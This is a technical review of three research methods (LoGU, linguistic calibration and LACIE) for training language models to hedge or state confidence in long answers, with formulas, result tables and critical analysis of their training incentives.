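In *LoGU*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, to write long answers that hedge the doubtful details and state the rest plainly. LoGU rewards a model for expressing uncertainty, while FactAlign rewards it for text that passes a fact check.

LoGU describes two problems. In "uncertainty suppression", a model hardly ever hedges, even about facts it doesn't know. In "uncertainty misalignment", it hedges the wrong claims. LoGU uses supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on hedged answers to address the first problem and DPO to address the second.

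### From a fact check to a hedge

Both stages need example answers, which LoGU makes out of the model's own text. One of the printed training pairs answers the question "Who is Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz?" The original answer is a fluent short biography without a single hedge. OpenAI's GPT-4o splits such an answer into atomic claims, compares each with retrieved passages (the FActScore method from the previous section) and labels it supported or refuted. It then rewrites refuted claims as hedges, leaves supported claims alone, and joins everything into a new text. Some of the changes to the Leibniz biography were:

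| Claim in the original answer | In the "good" answer |
|---|---|
| He was born on July 1, 1646 | Kept |
| He developed calculus independently of Newton | Kept |
| He invented the "Leibniz calculus" | Not sure whether he did |
| He produced over 4,000 letters and manuscripts | Exact number uncertain |
| He made significant contributions to physics | Not clear whether he did |
| He made significant contributions to diplomacy | Not clear whether he did |
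| He made significant contributions to law | Gone |

Leibniz did make major contributions to physics and work as a diplomat, as any encyclopedia confirms. The automatic check apparently rejected these claims, so the "good" answer casts doubt on them. The answer also credits him with calculus and then questions whether he invented the Leibniz calculus. One pair can't show how common such errors are, but fact checkers of this type do reject many true claims, as Amatya and colleagues found for VeriScore. In LoGU, each wrong rejection can train the model to hedge a true claim.

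Under LoGU's rewriting prompt, general phrases such as "I am not sure when" replace exact details. A false date of death in the Anning biography would therefore become "I am not sure when she died", and the reader would no longer have the year 1852 to look up. For dates and places, a LoGU hedge is close to openly abstaining on one detail. Hedges with "whether" keep the content of the claim, but their impersonal wording can mislead. Someone who reads that it is "not clear" whether Leibniz contributed to physics may conclude that historians disagree.

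Reassembly also introduces some inconsistencies. In a training answer about Queen Suthida of Thailand, the statement that she received the title of queen consort is followed a few sentences later by "I do not know what her specific royal title is".

To make a "bad" answer, GPT-4o instead hedges the supported claims and states the refuted ones without hedging. For example, a bad biography of Leibniz might express doubt about his date of birth but state the number of his letters as fact. This example is invented, because the published pair contains only the good answer and the original one.

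### The ratio α

Too many hedges make a text tiresome, so Yang and colleagues limit them with a target ratio α. Suppose an answer has *S* supported and *F* refuted claims. Its good version keeps all the supported claims and hedges this many of the refuted ones, chosen at random:

$$\min\Bigl(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,S,\;F\Bigr)$$

The procedure discards the other refuted claims before GPT-4o assembles the text. The bad version follows the same rule with *S* and *F* swapped, so it keeps every refuted claim, hedges a few supported ones and discards the rest.

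The main experiments use α = 0.2, which allows one hedge for every four supported claims. By a rough count, the good Leibniz biography states 18 claims without hedging, so it is allowed four hedged claims, and it has four. The limit is probably why the claim about law disappeared.

For answers with many errors, the limit means that the training examples delete most false claims instead of hedging them. Mistral's original biographies contain on average 17.7 supported and 27.9 refuted claims. A good version of such a biography would keep the supported claims, hedge 4.4 of the refuted ones and delete the other 23.5, about 84% of the errors, without putting a hedge in their place.

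### Training on good answers, then on pairs

In the SFT stage, each model imitates about 38,000 good answers. In the DPO stage, it learns from about 24,000 preference pairs. Each set contains a good, an original, and a bad answer, ranked in that order, and every combination of two answers forms a pair, giving three pairs per set. The frozen SFT model serves as the reference model.

Yang and colleagues train small adapters on the attention layers only, because they want to change how the model expresses the limits of its knowledge without altering that knowledge. Earlier research located much of a model's factual knowledge in its other layers.

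The prompts come from three collections: Bios (requests for biographies of people on Wikipedia), LongFact (detailed questions on 38 topics) and WildHallu (subjects that users raised in real conversations with chatbots). LongFact supplies about four-fifths of the DPO pairs. The main tests use the same three collections, so they measure performance on familiar kinds of question.

### Factual accuracy and uncertain accuracy

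*Factual accuracy* is the share of flat claims that are correct:

$$\text{factual accuracy}=\frac{\text{supported flat claims}}{\text{supported flat claims}+\text{refuted flat claims}}$$

This formula excludes hedged claims, so hedging a false claim raises factual accuracy by the same amount as deleting it.

*Uncertain accuracy*, also called uncertain precision, is the share of hedges that are in the right place:

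$$\text{uncertain accuracy}=\frac{\text{hedges on specific facts the model does not know}}{\text{all hedges}}$$

To test whether a model knows a fact, the researchers turn the claim into a short question and ask the original, untrained model. For example, if a trained model writes that it isn't sure when a company started, they ask the original model when the company started and count the hedge as correct if the reply is wrong. They don't count a vague hedge as correct, such as one about somebody's early life in general.

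The reasoning is that a model that can't answer a direct question is unlikely to get the fact right in a long text. That seems reasonable, but a model that answers a direct question correctly often gets the same fact wrong in a long text. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, asked 16 models 3,000 factual questions, both separately and in groups of five. For nearly every model, the short and long answers were both right or both wrong on only 73% to 78% of the facts. Most mismatches were facts that the model got right when asked separately and wrong in the long answer. LoGU's test would count a hedge on such a fact as misplaced, even though the unhedged claim would have been false.

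Accuracy in the long answers also fell from 51% for the first fact requested to 30% for the fifth. Whether a claim needs a hedge may therefore depend on where it comes in the text, and testing the claim with a separate question would miss this.

### Results for Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B

Yang and colleagues compared LoGU with four ways of prompting an untrained model. The simplest just tells it to express uncertainty about anything unfamiliar. Two others add examples, and the fourth has the model revise its own draft. The table gives percentages and includes only the simplest prompt:

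| Model and test | Factual accuracy: original | Prompt | SFT | SFT, then DPO | Uncertain accuracy: prompt | SFT | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, Bios | 38.8 | 43.6 | 54.5 | 65.4 | 76.6 | 77.1 | 80.7 |
| Mistral, LongFact | 86.2 | 88.5 | 88.6 | 91.3 | 29.9 | 43.5 | 54.6 |
| Mistral, WildHallu | 71.5 | 75.4 | 79.2 | 84.4 | 48.6 | 51.1 | 61.8 |
| Llama3, Bios | 51.9 | 53.8 | 58.5 | 71.4 | 65.4 | 69.7 | 70.9 |
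| Llama3, LongFact | 85.5 | 89.3 | 87.5 | 91.5 | 30.4 | 44.8 | 47.5 |
| Llama3, WildHallu | 74.4 | 78.7 | 78.9 | 86.0 | 45.8 | 44.6 | 52.8 |

The full method had the highest factual accuracy and uncertain accuracy in every row, including against the three prompting methods left out here. Adding DPO to SFT improved the results, raising uncertain accuracy by about 11 points for Mistral on LongFact and WildHallu.

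Uncertain accuracy is hard to compare between tests, because random hedging already scores close to the share of facts that the model doesn't know. In Mistral's original biographies, 61% of the claims are false, so random hedges might score around 60%, and an uncertain accuracy of 80.7% is a moderate improvement. On LongFact, only 14% of the original claims are false, so the lower score of 54.6% is about four times what random hedging might get. That score also means that nearly half of the hedges on LongFact are vague or cover facts that the model can supply when asked.

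Prompting sometimes left fewer false claims than LoGU. With the simplest prompt, Mistral made 1.85 false claims per LongFact answer, compared with 2.09 after LoGU, but the prompted model did so by making far fewer claims overall. Its accuracy and error count imply about 14 correct claims per answer, compared with 22 for the LoGU model.

### Where the gain comes from

Higher factual accuracy could come from hedging errors, omitting them or replacing them with correct claims. The average numbers of claims per answer help to separate these. (For Llama3, the correct claims follow from the published accuracy and error counts.)

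| Model and test | False claims: before | After LoGU | Correct claims: before | After LoGU | Hedges after LoGU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, Bios | 27.9 | 6.5 | 17.7 | 12.3 | 6.3 |
| Mistral, LongFact | 4.6 | 2.1 | 28.4 | 21.8 | 5.4 |
| Mistral, WildHallu | 8.3 | 3.5 | 20.8 | 18.9 | 4.5 |
| Llama3, Bios | 20.4 | 4.8 | 22 | 12 | not given |
| Llama3, LongFact | 7.5 | 2.4 | 44 | 25 | not given |
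| Llama3, WildHallu | 6.2 | 2.7 | 18 | 16 | not given |

The number of correct claims fell in every row, so the models did not become more accurate by learning new facts. On Mistral's biographies, false claims fell by 21.4 and hedges rose by 6.3. Even if every hedge replaced a false claim, about 15 of the false claims removed, or 70%, were dropped without a hedge. The biographies also shrank from 401 tokens to 256. Yang and colleagues do not regard this as a loss, since so much of the original text was false. That may well be right for a reader, but most of the gain does not come from hedging, and training for accuracy can also produce this kind of gain.

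The method worked much better on WildHallu. Mistral's answers had 4.8 fewer false claims, 1.9 fewer correct ones and 4.5 more hedges, so hedges could have replaced most of the false claims. The results were worst on LongFact, where Mistral lost 6.6 correct claims and 2.5 false ones, and now hedges more claims per answer than it originally got wrong. Llama3 lost about 19 correct claims and 5 false ones on the same dataset.

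After LoGU, the share of claims that Mistral hedges bears little relation to the share of false claims in its original answers. It hedges 25% of its claims on Bios (61% false in the original answers), 18% on LongFact (14%) and 17% on WildHallu (29%). All three hedging rates are near the 20% target set by α.

Omission alone can raise accuracy a great deal. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) describes SFT on the model's own answers after false claims are deleted or, in step-by-step problems, everything from the first error onwards is replaced with "Unsure from here". This raised the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama3 from 51% to 87% across biographies, mathematics, medicine and programming, but its answers were about half as complete as those from ordinary fine-tuning.

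HALT also tried marking doubtful passages as uncertain instead of deleting them, but left biographies out of that test because a model could add any number of "Uncertain" statements. LoGU's metrics have the same loophole, since a model gets full credit for hedging on any specific fact it doesn't know, even one nobody would expect in the answer. The limit on hedges in the training examples is the main protection against this.

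### The confidence at which hedging pays

The ratio α probably explains why so many errors disappear on biographies, while so many true claims disappear on LongFact. The calculation below is this report's own inference from the published recipe and Mistral's average claim counts.

Let *h* be the chance that a false claim becomes a hedge in the good answer, and *g* the chance that a true claim becomes a hedge in the bad answer. The rules for building the answers give

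$$h=\min\Bigl(1,\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{S}{F}\Bigr),\qquad g=\min\Bigl(1,\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{F}{S}\Bigr)$$

Now take claims of a kind that is true with probability *p*. When a pair sets a hedge against a flat statement, the hedge wins if the claim is false and loses if it is true. Wins occur in proportion to *h*(1 − *p*) and losses in proportion to *gp*. DPO therefore favours the hedge when

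$$p<\frac{h}{h+g}$$

The ratio *h*/*g* takes the place of the weight *w* in the earlier derivation of what DPO learns from hedged and flat claims. For biographies with α = 0.2, *h* is 0.25 × 17.7/27.9 = 0.16 and *g* is 0.25 × 27.9/17.7 = 0.39, so hedging is better than stating the claim flatly when confidence is below about 29%.

Omission works the same way. The good answer omits a false claim with chance 1 − *h*, and the bad answer omits a true one with chance 1 − *g*. Leaving a claim out therefore beats stating it flatly when *p* is below (1 − *h*)/((1 − *h*) + (1 − *g*)). The results for α = 0.2 are:

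| Test | *h* | *g* | A hedge beats a flat claim below | Omission beats a flat claim below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bios | 0.16 | 0.39 | 29% | 58% |
| WildHallu | 0.63 | 0.10 | 86% | 29% |
| LongFact | 1.00 | 0.04 | 96% | never |

The preference pairs for biographies favour omitting a claim with an even chance of being true rather than hedging it, while the pairs for LongFact favour hedging a claim that is 90% likely to be true. A developer seems unlikely to choose either behaviour on purpose. A reader would want a warning about a date of birth that is as likely to be wrong as right, and would probably prefer a plain statement when a claim is 90% likely to be true.

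The difference arises because the numbers of true and false claims determine how often each kind of lesson occurs. Where a model makes many errors, its good answers can include only a few of them as hedged claims, while its bad answers wrongly hedge many true claims. The training then discourages hedging on the subjects where the model most needs to hedge.

Changing α can move the hedging threshold. At α = 0.6 it would be 49% on Bios, 63% on WildHallu and 81% on LongFact, and all three approach 50% as α rises further. On Bios, however, any α up to about 0.39 gives the same 29%, because changing α within that range scales *h* and *g* equally. A developer who wanted the same threshold on every subject could fix the ratio directly. For example, hedging false claims three times as often as true ones would put the threshold at 75%.

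The calculation matches the broad pattern in the claim counts, with heavy omission on Bios and harmful hedging on LongFact. It is only approximate because one model trains on all three collections together, the pairs are whole texts, and average counts hide large differences between answers. The SFT stage also affects the result, since a reference model that seldom hedges lowers the threshold.

### DPO without supervised fine-tuning

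An ablation skips SFT and applies DPO to the original model. The figures are again percentages:

| Model and test | Factual accuracy: full method | DPO only | Uncertain accuracy: full method | DPO only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, Bios | 65.4 | 68.7 | 80.7 | 76.6 |
| Mistral, LongFact | 91.3 | 91.8 | 54.6 | 46.8 |
| Mistral, WildHallu | 84.4 | 83.4 | 61.8 | 52.2 |
| Llama3, Bios | 71.4 | 74.8 | 70.9 | 62.4 |
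| Llama3, LongFact | 91.5 | 90.1 | 47.5 | 42.1 |
| Llama3, WildHallu | 86.0 | 83.6 | 52.8 | 46.7 |

On biographies, DPO alone gave higher factual accuracy than the full method, by more than three points for both models, but it placed its hedges less well on every test. Yang and colleagues conclude that skipping SFT does serious damage, with uncertain accuracy falling even below that of SFT alone. In the published figures, uncertain accuracy is lower for DPO alone than for SFT alone in three of the six rows and slightly higher in the other three.

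The researchers also report that a model trained with DPO alone does not express uncertainty effectively. This fits the earlier point that a model that almost never hedges needs a large reward advantage to start. Omitting a doubtful claim is probably an easier change for such a model than hedging it, and it earns just as much reward for factual accuracy.

Another possible cause is that the DPO loss constrains only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) describes "likelihood displacement", in which the preferred answers become less likely during training even though the loss keeps falling. If this happened in LoGU, the model would move away from unhedged false claims without moving towards the hedged versions. Nobody has measured whether this happened, so it remains a guess.

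### Learning from another model's mistakes

Yang and colleagues also trained Llama3-8B on examples made from Mistral's answers. Those examples hedge what Mistral got wrong, which may not be what Llama3 gets wrong. After both training stages, factual accuracy was 1.6 to 3.3 points lower and uncertain accuracy was 2.2 to 3.4 points lower than with examples made from Llama3's own answers. With SFT alone, factual accuracy on biographies was 46.8%, below the untrained model's 51.9%. FLAME's pilot study had a similar outcome.

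The researchers take the losses as a reason to use a model's own answers for DPO. But the losses in uncertain accuracy are small. If the hedges depended closely on what Llama3 in particular knows, Mistral's errors should have been a poor guide and the losses larger. Perhaps the two models fail on the same obscure people, or perhaps training teaches a rule of thumb about which types of claim are risky.

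The hedges themselves give the rule of thumb some support. In biographies, prompted models tend to hedge broadly, for instance about a person's early life. LoGU models hedge specific details, and dates make up 26% of the well-placed hedges for Mistral and 39% for Llama3. A model that had only learned to hedge dates would produce many such hedges. It would also hedge correct dates, as an SFT-trained model did in a printed answer about Aegon the Conqueror, a king in George R. R. Martin's novels. The original answer gave his year of birth correctly, but the trained model wrote that it was not sure of it. Comparing LoGU with a rule that hedges every date would show how much of LoGU's success depends on self-knowledge.

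### Human ratings

Three computer science graduates rated Mistral's answers to 100 questions for helpfulness and fluency, on scales from 1 to 5. They rated the LoGU answers with α = 0.2 the most helpful, ahead of the original answers and those from the simplest prompt, but slightly less fluent than the original answers. Both ratings fell noticeably at α = 0.6, which supports keeping hedges to a modest share of the text. The raters agreed well (Fleiss' kappa was 0.759, where 1 is perfect agreement).

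However, the ratings are little evidence of how helpful ordinary readers would find the answers. The raters saw each answer with its correct, incorrect and uncertain claims highlighted. They were told to base the helpfulness score on the balance between the three, and that uncertainty is generally better than incorrect information on critical points. Under those rules, an answer with fewer errors and some hedges should score well almost automatically. Ordinary readers have no highlighting, and hedges are meant to show them which claims might be wrong.

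### Unhedged errors and missing degrees

Uncertain accuracy is the share of hedges that are justified, so it doesn't measure how many doubtful claims the model hedges. A model that hedged one unknown fact and invented twenty others would score 100%. In Mistral's biographies, about 5.1 of the 6.3 hedges are justified and 6.5 false claims are stated without a hedge, so the model hedges roughly 44% of the claims that need it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later measured this share directly in *UNCLE*, using other questions, and got similar figures for LoGU-style training, 38% for Mistral and 41% for Llama3.

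LoGU's hedges also don't express degrees of uncertainty. A claim with a 60% chance of being true gets the same "I am not sure" as one with a 5% chance. Yang and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that any hedge already warns of a risk, that people struggle to tell 60% from 80%, and that a long text full of percentages is tiring to read. These are fair points about percentages, but words can express degrees too, and that would help a reader decide which of six hedged details to check first. *LoVeC* (2026) uses numerical scores instead.

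A deeper problem is that LoGU's training labels do not match its stated goal. Yang and colleagues define misalignment as a gap between the uncertainty a model expresses and its actual uncertainty, so their goal is faithful calibration. But they label claims by checking them against outside sources, which tests factual calibration instead. LoGU therefore trains a model to hedge even the errors it is sure of, and to state its lucky guesses without hedging. With enough examples, the model may learn a sensible estimate of the risk of error for each kind of claim, but its hedge on any one claim need not match its own confidence. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) avoids this mismatch by choosing each hedge from the model's sampled confidence, but it leaves the model's confident errors unhedged.

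## Experiments that train against a reader: linguistic calibration and LACIE

LoGU trains a model to hedge claims that fail a fact check. FactAlign also uses fact checks, but to make false claims rarer, not to teach hedging. Neither method accounts for what a reader would conclude from the text, so in LoGU a hedge that people misread counts as much as a clear one. In two projects from 2024, linguistic calibration and LACIE, a second language model acts as the reader, and the training signal depends on what it infers from each answer or whether it accepts the answer.

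### Calibrating the reader's forecast

Band and colleagues define calibration through a question that comes up later. A user asks a model for a text *z*. Some time afterwards the user faces a question *x* and uses the text to form a forecast *f*(*x*, *z*), which gives a probability to each possible answer. The model is *linguistically calibrated* for that reader if the reader's forecasts are calibrated. In the version that the experiments measure, this means

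$$\Pr\Bigl(y=\arg\max_{y'} f(x,z)_{y'}\;\Big|\;\max_{y'} f(x,z)_{y'}=b\Bigr)=b$$

for every confidence level *b*, where *y* is the true answer. This is the usual definition of calibration, applied to the reader's top forecast. The text may use percentages, hedges or a list of alternatives, provided that the reader arrives at the right forecast. The definition also suits long answers, because each question picks out the part of the text that bears on it.

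Calibrated forecasts help readers make decisions. A reader who may also say "I don't know" can apply the abstention threshold *t* from the theory section to the top forecast, with *t* set by how bad an error would be. Band and colleagues adapt an earlier theorem, which guarantees that with calibrated forecasts no other threshold does better on average and that readers can work out their average loss in advance. A quiz player might answer at 60% confidence, while a doctor might want 95%. The same text can serve both, whereas a model that hedges below some fixed confidence applies one threshold to every reader.

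### Summary distillation

The experiments start from Llama 2 7B, a small open model that rarely states a confidence. The first training step, *summary distillation*, uses 10,000 questions from TriviaQA. Llama 2 writes eight paragraphs on the subject of each question. Anthropic's Claude 2 then merges them into one paragraph and attaches a confidence to each claim, based on how many of the eight contain it. If six paragraphs name the same book, the merged version might give that book a 75% chance. Llama 2 then learns by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to write such a paragraph without the eight drafts.

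These confidences reflect how often the model's answers agree with each other, so the first step aims at faithful calibration. The second step aims at factual calibration, using reinforcement learning with known correct answers. If the model consistently repeated a popular error, the first step would teach it to state the error confidently, and the second would reduce its reward for doing so.

### From a query to a reward

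The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader assigns to the correct answer. This is the log score, which is strictly proper. Consulting Claude about every paragraph would be slow and expensive, so Band and colleagues trained two small models to imitate its forecasts. One lists the possible answers that a paragraph contains, and the other gives each answer a probability.

One of the trained model's printed test answers can illustrate the calculation:

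1. The TriviaQA question asks for the classic book in which a boy hides in a ship's barrel of apples. Claude turns it into a request for a paragraph about that book.
2. The model writes a paragraph that gives *Treasure Island* a 75% chance, *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* 15%, *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* 5% and "another book" 5%. It adds some details of the plot.
3. A reader who takes the figures literally extracts the three titles with probabilities of 0.75, 0.15 and 0.05.
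4. The correct answer is *Treasure Island*, so the log score is ln 0.75 = −0.29.

A flat statement that the book is *Treasure Island* would have scored 0, the maximum, while one naming the wrong book would have scored −9.2, the floor that Band and colleagues set to avoid infinite losses. If the model's best guess is right 75% of the time and a single alternative is right otherwise, stating the best guess flatly scores −2.3 on average. Giving the two answers probabilities of 75% and 25% scores −0.56 on average.

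The reward also subtracts five times the gap between 1 and the sum of the second reader model's probabilities. That model scores each answer separately, so its probabilities need not add up to 1, and without the penalty a paragraph could gain by making several incompatible answers look certain. In the example, the probabilities of the three titles add up to 0.95, so the paragraph loses another 0.25. Band and colleagues prove that any multiplier above 1 keeps the whole rule strictly proper.

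### Answers the model cannot name

The proof assumes that the forecast can cover every possible answer, but a paragraph has room for only a few. A short calculation, not in the paper, shows why this matters. Suppose the model assigns a 45% probability to *Treasure Island*, 5% to *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, and 50% to books it cannot name. If it writes these probabilities and the reader extracts only the two titles, the average reward is about −7.6. If it doubles the two titles' probabilities, to 90% and 10%, the average reward rises to −4.8. Most of the difference comes from the penalty on the sum, but doubling would raise the average reward even without that penalty, because probability assigned to "another book" never adds to the reward.

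The reward therefore favours stating how likely an answer is *if the truth is among the named candidates*. This figure is close to the answer's actual probability of being correct on easy subjects but far above it on hard ones. Many of the paragraphs printed in the paper divide exactly 100% among the answers they name. One biology paragraph gives three candidates 70%, 20% and 10%, and the correct answer is the one given 10%.

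### Results for Llama 2 7B

The main baseline, "Factuality RL", is also a version of Llama 2 7B, trained on TriviaQA to give correct answers. It has the same goal as FactAlign and learns no hedging. *Reader ECE* is the expected calibration error of the reader's top forecast, with Claude as the reader except in the last row:

| Test | Factuality RL: accuracy | Reader ECE | Summary distillation: accuracy | Reader ECE | Both steps: accuracy | Reader ECE |
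|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.3% | 0.367 | 61.0% | 0.166 | 64.7% | 0.108 |
| Jeopardy (quiz questions) | 64.1% | 0.359 | 62.5% | 0.162 | 65.7% | 0.088 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 56.1% | 0.439 | 54.9% | 0.313 | 56.9% | 0.213 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 38.0% | 0.620 | 38.5% | 0.389 | 38.9% | 0.342 |
| TriviaQA, human readers | 59.6% | 0.404 | 57.4% | 0.163 | 60.1% | 0.116 |

The full method kept the accuracy of the baseline and had a much lower ECE on every test. But the comparison puts the baseline at a disadvantage because its text contains no confidence statements. The evaluation therefore assigns it a confidence of 100%, which makes its ECE equal to its error rate. Adding "I am 63% sure" to each of its TriviaQA paragraphs would have removed nearly all of its ECE there without helping anyone identify the wrong answers. Band and colleagues address this problem by plotting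 accuracy at each confidence level. On TriviaQA, the full method's confidences cover a wide range, and accuracy rises with them.

The procedure that supplied the training examples is a tougher baseline. Drawing eight paragraphs from Llama 2 for each test question and having Claude merge them gave an ECE of 0.112 on TriviaQA. The trained model matched this with a single paragraph, and summary distillation alone did not, so the reinforcement learning improved calibration. A 2023 version of GPT-4 answered more questions correctly than the trained model (78%) but was less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.212 when prompted to state probabilities.

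On unfamiliar subjects the trained model remained badly overconfident. If overconfidence explains nearly all of the calibration error, average confidence is roughly accuracy plus ECE, which gives 76% on TriviaQA, 75% on Jeopardy, 78% on SciQ and 73% on BioASQ. From TriviaQA to BioASQ, accuracy fell by 26 percentage points, while estimated confidence fell by only 3. The incentive to spread 100% over the named answers could produce this pattern. So could overfitting to trivia, where a confidence of about 75% for the top answer is often reasonable.

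### Biographies and human readers

The reward depends on one question per paragraph, so it doesn't score the other claims in the text. Band and colleagues therefore also tested biographies of 500 people, a task not used in training. They split each biography into atomic claims and checked them against Wikipedia, much as FActScore does. Claude converted each hedge into a probability using a table from an older study of human readers, in which "likely" means 0.75 and "possible" means 0.3.

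The full method had a claim-level ECE of 0.266, compared with 0.601 for Factuality RL and 0.301 after summary distillation alone. The share of correct claims was 46.8%, compared with 39.9% for Factuality RL. Band and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to less precise claims, which are easier to get right. The model has learned to hedge throughout a text, but these hedges are much less accurate than those on the main question of a trivia paragraph.

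One printed example, a biography of the Formula One car designer Rory Byrne, shows how stated uncertainty can both help and mislead a reader. It gives a 75% chance that he worked for Ferrari and McLaren and a 50% chance that he designed cars for Williams, Benetton and Lotus. It also expresses uncertainty about whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland, but Byrne is South African. This warns the reader that the birthplace is doubtful, but falsely implies that it must be one of those two countries.

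The human evaluation on TriviaQA covered 1,008 questions, and its results agreed closely with those of the simulated evaluation. It tested whether people can extract the stated confidence from the text, which is easier than testing what they would come to believe. The crowdworkers saw the correct answer along with each paragraph, since they also had to judge whether the paragraph's top answer was right. Their instructions were to read literally, with examples that used numbers.

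Band and colleagues also selected human readers in a way that favoured agreement with Claude. They chose 15 of 117 applicants using two tests with unambiguous examples, then dropped five whose agreement with Claude fell sharply in the main task. Even so, the correlation between human and Claude readings of the full method's confidence was only 0.63, compared with 0.89 between two human readers on a small sample. Some of the difficulty probably comes from verbal hedges, whose interpretation Band and colleagues name as a subject for future work.

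### LACIE: a speaker and a listener

*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) also trains a model on a simulated reader's reactions, but it uses DPO and a much simpler reaction, in which the reader either accepts or rejects an answer. The method also covers implicit confidence, such as a firm tone or a lot of detail, which can persuade people without any explicit marker of confidence.

A *speaker* model, Mistral-7B, answers each of 10,000 TriviaQA questions ten times. It is prompted to write one or two sentences that reflect how confident it is and why. A *listener* model, also Mistral-7B, reads every response and gives a probability of accepting it. The listener is prompted to pretend to know nothing about the world and to judge only by the phrasing.

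Even with that instruction, the listener accepted most responses when it was the same model as the speaker, apparently because it would have given the same answers itself. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues therefore mask the answer before the listener sees the text. In the prompt's two examples, the listener should accept when the speaker is 100% sure that someone whose name is masked wrote *Paradise Lost*, and reject when the speaker has no idea and guesses at random.

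A response counts as accepted if its acceptance probability is above 0.66, the median in the training data. About half of the training responses therefore count as accepted, regardless of how many are correct. Accepted responses sound surer than usual for this model, so the label does not correspond to any particular chance of being right.

### What the preference order teaches

Each response is now correct or wrong, and accepted or rejected. The best outcomes are a correct answer that the listener accepts and a wrong answer that the listener rejects, and these two rank equally. A correct answer that the listener rejects comes next, and a wrong answer that the listener accepts is the worst. This order yields five kinds of preference pair, and Stengel-Eskin and colleagues include 2,757 of each, or 13,785 in all:

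| Winning response | Losing response | What the pair favours |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, accepted | Correct, rejected | Sounding sure |
| Wrong, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Sounding doubtful |
| Correct, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Being right |
| Correct, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Being right and sounding doubtful |
| Wrong, rejected | Correct, rejected | Being wrong |

The last column is an interpretation of the published order. Two kinds of pair favour a doubtful tone and only one favours a confident tone, so the data lean towards caution, as intended. In the last row, where both responses sound doubtful, the wrong one is preferred because the listener was right to reject it. This makes sense as a judgement of tone, but DPO trains on the whole response, so a fifth of the pairs teach the model to favour a wrong answer over a right one. Two other kinds of pair favour correct answers,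 which probably limits the damage.

A proper scoring rule has no such side effect. Under the log score, a paragraph that gives the correct answer a 30% chance scores −1.2, while one that leaves it out scores −9.2, so the model does better by naming the correct answer, even doubtfully. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) shows that RLCR, the Brier-reward method from the theory section, has a similar guarantee without using a reader.

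Linguistic calibration trains a model to give readers an accurate probability and lets them decide how cautious to be. LACIE makes part of that decision for them by ranking the acceptance of a wrong answer as worse than the rejection of a correct one. The ranking does not specify how much worse, but the human study assigned points to each outcome: +1 for accepting a correct answer or rejecting a wrong one, −1 for accepting a wrong answer and −0.5 for rejecting a correct one. Under this scoring, accepting an answer scores better on average than rejecting it only if its chance of being correct is above 4/7, or 57%, although the instructions told participants to use 50%. A doctor would want a higher threshold, and Stengel-Eskin and colleagues accept that their ranking will not suit every use.

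### Results with the simulated listener

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained three base models, which had no prior instruction tuning, and tested them on 1,000 new TriviaQA questions. AUROC is the same measure as Leng and colleagues' AUC, here computed from the listener's acceptance probabilities. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the listener accepts.

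| Speaker | AUROC: before | After | Precision: before | After | Recall: before | After | Abstained: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 1% | 25% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 13% | 35% |
| Llama3-70B | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 13% | 33% |

AUROC rose by 20.7 points on average (on a scale of 100), and calibration error fell by 7.8 points. The AUROC gain is more informative because it means the listener could often tell correct answers from wrong ones by their wording after training, when before it barely could. Training on correctness alone, which has the same aim as FactAlign, gave an AUROC of only 58 to 65, so the extra benefit comes from including the listener's reaction in the preferences.

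After training, the listener accepted fewer wrong answers from Mistral (109, down from 250), but also fewer correct ones (252, down from 370). This is a loss of about five accepted correct answers for every six accepted wrong answers avoided. Many of these losses come from abstention, which appeared although no training example contained it. The abstentions were selective. Untrained Mistral was correct on 33% of the questions where the trained model abstained and on 62% of the others. For Llama3-70B, these figures were 47% and 64%, so nearly half of its abstentions withheld an answer that the untrained model would have got right.

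Prompting is a strong alternative to LACIE for the largest model. When prompted for a numerical confidence, Llama3-70B reached a precision of 0.83, a recall of 0.97 and a calibration error of 0.09. LACIE applied to the instruction-tuned version of the same model gave 0.79, 0.87 and 0.15, with almost the same AUROC (0.70 against 0.69). Only the LACIE-trained base model had a much better AUROC, but its recall was only 0.40. With the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, LACIE had clearly higher precision than prompting.

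These scores come from the same listener that produced the training data, so a speaker could improve them by learning that listener's quirks. When Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained Mistral with Llama3-8B as the listener instead, AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.65, about half the gain with the Mistral listener. Much of the effect evidently depends on the choice of listener.

### People as listeners

The human study is the better test. Five crowdworkers accepted or rejected answers to 100 trivia questions, half of which the original Mistral had answered correctly. The answers supposedly came from a teammate in a game. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues excluded every answer where the participant already knew the solution, leaving 79 answers from the original model and 78 from the trained one:

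| Mistral-7B | Correct, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Correct, rejected | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31 | 32 | 6 | 0.49 |
| With LACIE | 30 | 17 | 7 | 0.64 |

People accepted 47% fewer wrong answers. They also accepted almost as many correct ones, which is encouraging because the simulated listener had rejected many more correct answers. This is stronger evidence about belief than the human evaluation of linguistic calibration, because the participants did not know the answers and had to rely on the wording.

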